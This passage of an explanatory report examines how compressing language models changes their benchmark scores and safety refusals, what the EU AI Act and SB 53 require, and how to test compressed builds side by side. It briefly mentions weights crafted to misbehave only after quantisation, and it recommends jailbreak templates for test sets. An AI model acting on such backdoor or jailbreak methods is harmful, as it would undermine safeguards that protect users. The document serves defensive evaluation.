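I is zero if the two losses add up. On GSM8K and MMLU, the combined versions of Falcon3-1B scored 16 to 20 points lower than expected from adding the separate losses, and several combinations got every GSM8K problem wrong. On TruthfulQA, the Falcon combinations scored about 7 points higher than expected, and the Llama-3.2-1B combinations scored 12 to 14 points higher.

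Bouriel suggests that moderate combined compression might help applications that need factual reliability, but this seems unwise when the same treatment destroys general knowledge. A damaged model may do better on TruthfulQA because it has lost popular misconceptions along with other knowledge, or because its choices have become closer to random guesses. Agnihotri and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored higher on this test after rounding that left many of its written answers incoherent.

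The extra damage from combining pruning with rounding peaked when pruning removed 20 to 30% of the weights and faded at 50%. The fading doesn't show that the combination is safer at 50%, because the interaction (I) also shrinks when pruning alone leaves little score to lose. Suppose a model scores 35 originally, 30 after light pruning alone and 33 after rounding alone. If doing both gives a score of 10, I = 10 − 30 − 33 + 35 = −18. If heavy pruning alone cuts the score to 2, the combined score can't fall below zero, so I can't fall below 0 − 2 − 33 + 35 = 0.

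Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that pruning and rounding worked well together in RoBERTa, especially when they pruned 30 to 40% of the weights and rounded the rest to 6 or 8 bits. They retrained after pruning and Bouriel did not, which probably explains much of the difference. Without retraining or special hardware, pruning had little benefit in Bouriel's tests. Pruning alone barely changed memory use, while rounding to 4 bits cut it by a factor of two to three.

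## What should be checked before a compressed model is deployed?

The best evidence about a compressed model comes from testing the exact build that people will use alongside the original, on the same prompts. The law seldom requires this. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the damage from compression or to decide which builds need testing, but have mostly tried them only on their own models and data.

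### Who compresses models, and what they test

Developers, hosting companies and volunteers all compress models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can round them and upload the result, so a popular model soon exists in many versions that its developer never tested. Ferrara says that people usually use a different version from the one the developer evaluated, but gives no figures.

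OpenAI's gpt-oss is a pair of open models with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the developers rounded most of the weights to 4.25 bits each during the later stages of training. All the evaluations used the same format, according to OpenAI's project page, *gpt-oss*, so the published scores describe the compressed models that people download.

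SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* lists the parts of these models that keep more bits per parameter: the attention layers, the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer and the router (which chooses the parts of the network that process each token). These parts make up a larger share of the smaller model, so its file averages about 5.3 bits per parameter, compared with 4.5 for the larger one.

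OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss do not cover versions that a company has adapted to its own data. For this adaptation, the chip maker NVIDIA recommends converting the weights to 16 bits, training further, and then compressing the model again with quantisation-aware training.

Ferrara points out that identical model files can run at different precision, because the host's software decides how to do the arithmetic. Some hosts publish the details, such as NVIDIA, whose *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists the number format, the software and the test hardware. If a host doesn't state its precision, customers can't tell which published evaluations apply to the model they are using. They can, however, send the host a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with those of a reference copy.

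Safety filters, the separate models that some companies use to screen requests and answers, should also be checked if they are compressed. Compression could make a filter miss harmful text or block harmless text, even if the main model is unchanged.

### Does an evaluation carry over?

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build it was run on. He wants evaluations to record that build's precision and configuration, and to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

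The first request takes little effort to meet and is hard to object to. The principle behind it is a little too strict, because a test of the original model is still evidence about its compressed version, especially at 8 bits. The strength of that evidence depends on the risk. The original's results usually give a reasonable upper limit on what the compressed model knows about making a weapon, since rounding rarely adds knowledge, but they give no such limit on the risk that it will stop refusing harmful requests.

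### What the law counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, modifying such a model may create a new one under the Act, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to settle this question. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

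When the original developer compresses a model, the result counts as the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that anything developers do to their own model after the main training run, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle. The developer's duties therefore still apply, but this rule does not require the developer to test the compressed build separately.

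Other people who modify a model become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If they cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields.

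Post-training quantisation will not reach these thresholds. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a relatively elaborate method that takes 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. Even at a generous 10^15 operations a second, that is 2.4 × 10^18 operations, and the lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 14,000 times as high.

Quantisation-aware training takes more computation, but it could still be too little to give someone the duties of a provider. If rounding begins after 90% of the training, as *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* recommends, the remaining 10% is only a ninth of the training that came before it. A volunteer who rounds a model to 2 bits will therefore normally have no duties as a provider, and the original developer had no part in making the 2-bit version.

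There may be a way around this gap, because the compute threshold is only an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a compressed model that has lost most of its refusals might meet it. The Commission accepts that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefers a measure that providers can easily estimate.

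Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety rules, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, apply only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign must run quick evaluations at trigger points they define themselves. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, training computation and user access. Compression is not among them, but a company could add it. Signatories must also review their safety procedures if they have reason to think a model's safeguards have become materially less effective, but they might not know whether compression has had this effect unless they test the compressed model.

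Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can skip independent evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, showing this depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Such performance would be weak evidence that a compressed build is safe, since Kadadekar found builds whose quality scores held steady while their refusals fell sharply.

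Many of the models run in compressed form are probably too small for the code to apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. That comes to at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

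California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A heavily compressed version might count as substantially modified, but rounding a smaller model's weights adds far too little computation to bring it under the law.

The AI Act's robustness rules for high-risk systems, which *Lost in Vagueness* examines, may be more useful here because they apply to the finished system. If a company builds a 4-bit model into a high-risk medical product, the product has to be robust with that model inside it.

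### Testing the two builds side by side

A tester should first record exactly what is being tested, including the file's hash (a short code that changes if the file does), its average bits per weight and the software that runs it. The original and compressed models should then answer the same prompts under the same conditions. Ferrara, for example, kept the randomness setting, the maximum answer length and the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins) constant. An error in the template can look like damage from compression. Running the original twice shows how many answers change for reasons unrelated to compression.

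The test prompts should come mainly from the model's intended use, with a separate set for safety. The safety set needs harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, including the ready-made templates that still work against larger models. It should also include longer conversations and prompts in other languages. It needs harmless requests that sound alarming as well, because a compressed model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything. The Qwen model in Ferrara's study refused about a third of such harmless requests before compression, and compression hardly changed that.

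Multiple-choice tests are useful for checking knowledge, but testers should also have the model write full answers. They should count garbled answers separately from unsafe ones and rate how serious each failure is. When an independent judge rated 48 answers that a first judge had marked as stereotyped, the average severity was 1.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. None scored 4, and 10 scored 0, so about a fifth may not have been stereotyped.

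Automated judges are more reliable on some questions than on others. In Kadadekar's study, two judges agreed on 98.0% of answers about social bias and 91.1% of refusals, but on only 73.8% of answers to TruthfulQA. A 5-point change on TruthfulQA would therefore mean little without a human check. People should read a sample of the answers, starting with those the judges disagree on.

Evaluators should split results by language and by the groups of people whom errors could affect. For a fair comparison between languages, the prompts must have the same content in each. Ferrara translated 40 English prompts into seven other languages by machine, then translated them back to check for changes in meaning. Native speakers should still review such translations, since a prompt can keep its meaning when translated back and still sound unnatural.

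An image classifier should be tested on pictures with noise, blur and unfamiliar styles, and against adversarial attacks that don't use gradients. A language model that operates other software should be tested on the actions it takes. Li and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantisation and pruning made models worse at using tools while their general abilities stayed comparatively stable. They also recommend checking resistance to hardware faults, because a single wrong bit can matter more when each number has fewer bits.

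A model from an unknown source needs particular care, because someone can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after compression.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose that the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and we want to know whether the compressed one refuses only 90%. If each build gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per build is approximately

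n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The result is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per build.

Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 prompts per build, while 100 prompts would reliably reveal only a fall of about 12 points or more.

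Testing the original and compressed models on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because the difference in their refusal rates depends only on the refusals that the compressed model loses or gains. In every row of the table, the overall refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%.

| Refusals lost, as a share of all prompts | Refusals gained | Prompts needed, each given to both builds |
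|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 6% | 1% | about 220 |
| 8% | 3% | about 340 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | about 440 |

In the last row, the two builds' decisions are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. A tester who doesn't know how many decisions will change should plan for about 430 prompts, then count the lost and gained refusals separately.

These numbers apply to each language or group the tester wants to assess separately, so eight languages would need about 3,440 prompts. Eight comparisons also create about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to about 5% raises the number to roughly 700 prompts per language for each build. For a smaller effect in his own study, Ferrara estimates that each model and precision level needs several hundred to more than a thousand paired prompts.

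Finding no significant fall in the refusal rate does not show that the builds are equally safe. The tester must decide in advance how large a fall would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. If both builds truly refuse 95% of requests, testing about 300 prompts per build gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point fall. Kadadekar used practical limits of this kind but did not run formal equivalence tests.

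Detecting rare but serious failures requires larger samples. If none of 300 sampled answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 dangerous answers per million.

### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to compress less. In Kadadekar's study, four of the five AWQ builds and five of the six GPTQ builds failed the full set of checks. Among the GGUF builds, three of six failed at 2 bits, one of six at both 3 and 4 bits, and none at 5 bits or above. Kadadekar calls the 5-bit format a conservative floor for review, not a guarantee. One extra bit per weight adds about 9 GB to a model with 70 billion parameters.

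Another option, which many formats already use, is to give extra bits only to the most sensitive parts of the model. In the "2-bit" Qwen file that Ferrara measured, the largest group of weights has 2.14 bits per weight, the attention layers have 3.55 and the output layer has 4.53. But compression tools usually choose those parts for their effect on general ability, not on safety. Al Hakim and colleagues, cited by Ferrara, instead protect the weights that matter most for bias.

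Tan and colleagues build safety into quantisation. They start with a model trained to refuse malicious requests, and fit a simple classifier to each layer that separates its internal values for harmless requests from those for malicious ones. Fine-tuning the model on new data can then weaken its refusals. When they quantise the fine-tuned model, they choose the scaling and clipping settings to keep the internal values for harmless requests nearly the same and to move those for malicious requests further to the malicious side of each classifier's boundary.

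One defence was tested on versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, fine-tuned on data with up to 20% malicious examples. The average harmful score (lower is safer) was 7.6% with this defence, 12.7% with the best competing method and 37.3% with no defence. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower with this defence than with none.

The method worked well at repairing damage from fine-tuning, but the main tests used 8 bits, at which rounding usually does little harm. The results therefore do not show whether it would restore refusals lost to 4-bit rounding. Anyone who uses it should also check harmless requests that sound alarming, since the method could push those to the malicious side too.

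Kadadekar proposes a screening index to decide which compressed builds need full safety tests. The index combines changes in four features of a model's refusals: how often it uses its most common opening, how many different openings it uses, how evenly it spreads its refusals among them, and how long the refusals are. Of the 45 compressed builds, 23 scored below 0.10, which counts as low risk. The index flagged for testing all ten builds in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality had held up or dropped only slightly.

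With only ten such builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar also used the same 45 builds to choose the features, weights and cutoff. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. Kadadekar says that anyone using the index elsewhere should recalibrate it.

A much simpler rule would have done almost as well on these data. Testing every build that used AWQ, GPTQ, or GGUF at 2 or 3 bits would have caught all ten dangerous builds and left 22 other builds in the low-risk group, one fewer than the index did. This rule was also chosen after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models. But it requires no calculation, whereas the index requires the tester to collect answers to harmful requests from both builds, which is most of the work of a direct refusal test.

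### What people would lose without compression

At 16 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 GB and need at least three 80 GB chips. The released version fits on one, which saves money and electricity. The 20-billion-parameter model would need about 42 GB at 16 bits, but its released version runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. Ferrara, who wants stricter testing, accepts that compression makes capable models available to people who cannot rent a data centre.

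Without compression, many of these people would have to use a smaller model. OpenAI's scores for the two gpt-oss models, both released at about 4 bits, give an idea of what people might lose by doing so. HealthBench rates answers in realistic conversations about health. The language rows come from a professionally translated version of MMLU.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 42.5 |
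| HealthBench, hard questions | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| MMLU in Spanish | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| MMLU in Yoruba | 62.4 | 50.1 |

Someone with one 80 GB chip could run the larger model at 4 bits or the smaller one at 16. For health questions, compression would have to lower the larger model's score by about 15 points before the smaller one became the better choice, assuming the smaller model's score would stay about the same at 16 bits. For competition mathematics, a drop of one point would be enough. The Yoruba scores show that switching to a smaller model to avoid compression could also harm speakers of less widely used languages.

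The smaller model is also no safer than the larger one. It did worse on six of the eight kinds of prohibited request that NVIDIA lists and equally well on the other two, although no gap exceeded 3 points.

Running a model locally can also protect privacy, because prompts need not leave the device. OpenAI mentions this as a benefit for global health, along with lower cost. Li and colleagues add faster responses, more resilient operation, and compliance with laws that restrict where data may go. Instead of compressing a model that is too large for the device, developers can run part of it there and the rest on a server. The device must then send intermediate values over the network, and Li and colleagues cite work in which attackers reconstructed private prompts from such values. A compressed model that fits entirely on the device avoids this risk.

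Cost is a weak reason not to test a widely used build. If each build answers 430 prompts with 500 tokens per answer, the two produce 430,000 tokens in total, which is a small job for a data-centre chip. Human review is more expensive, and a volunteer who uploads twenty versions of every new model cannot be expected to arrange it for each one. A more practical approach would be for developers to test and publish a few compressed builds, and for hosts to say which of those they run.
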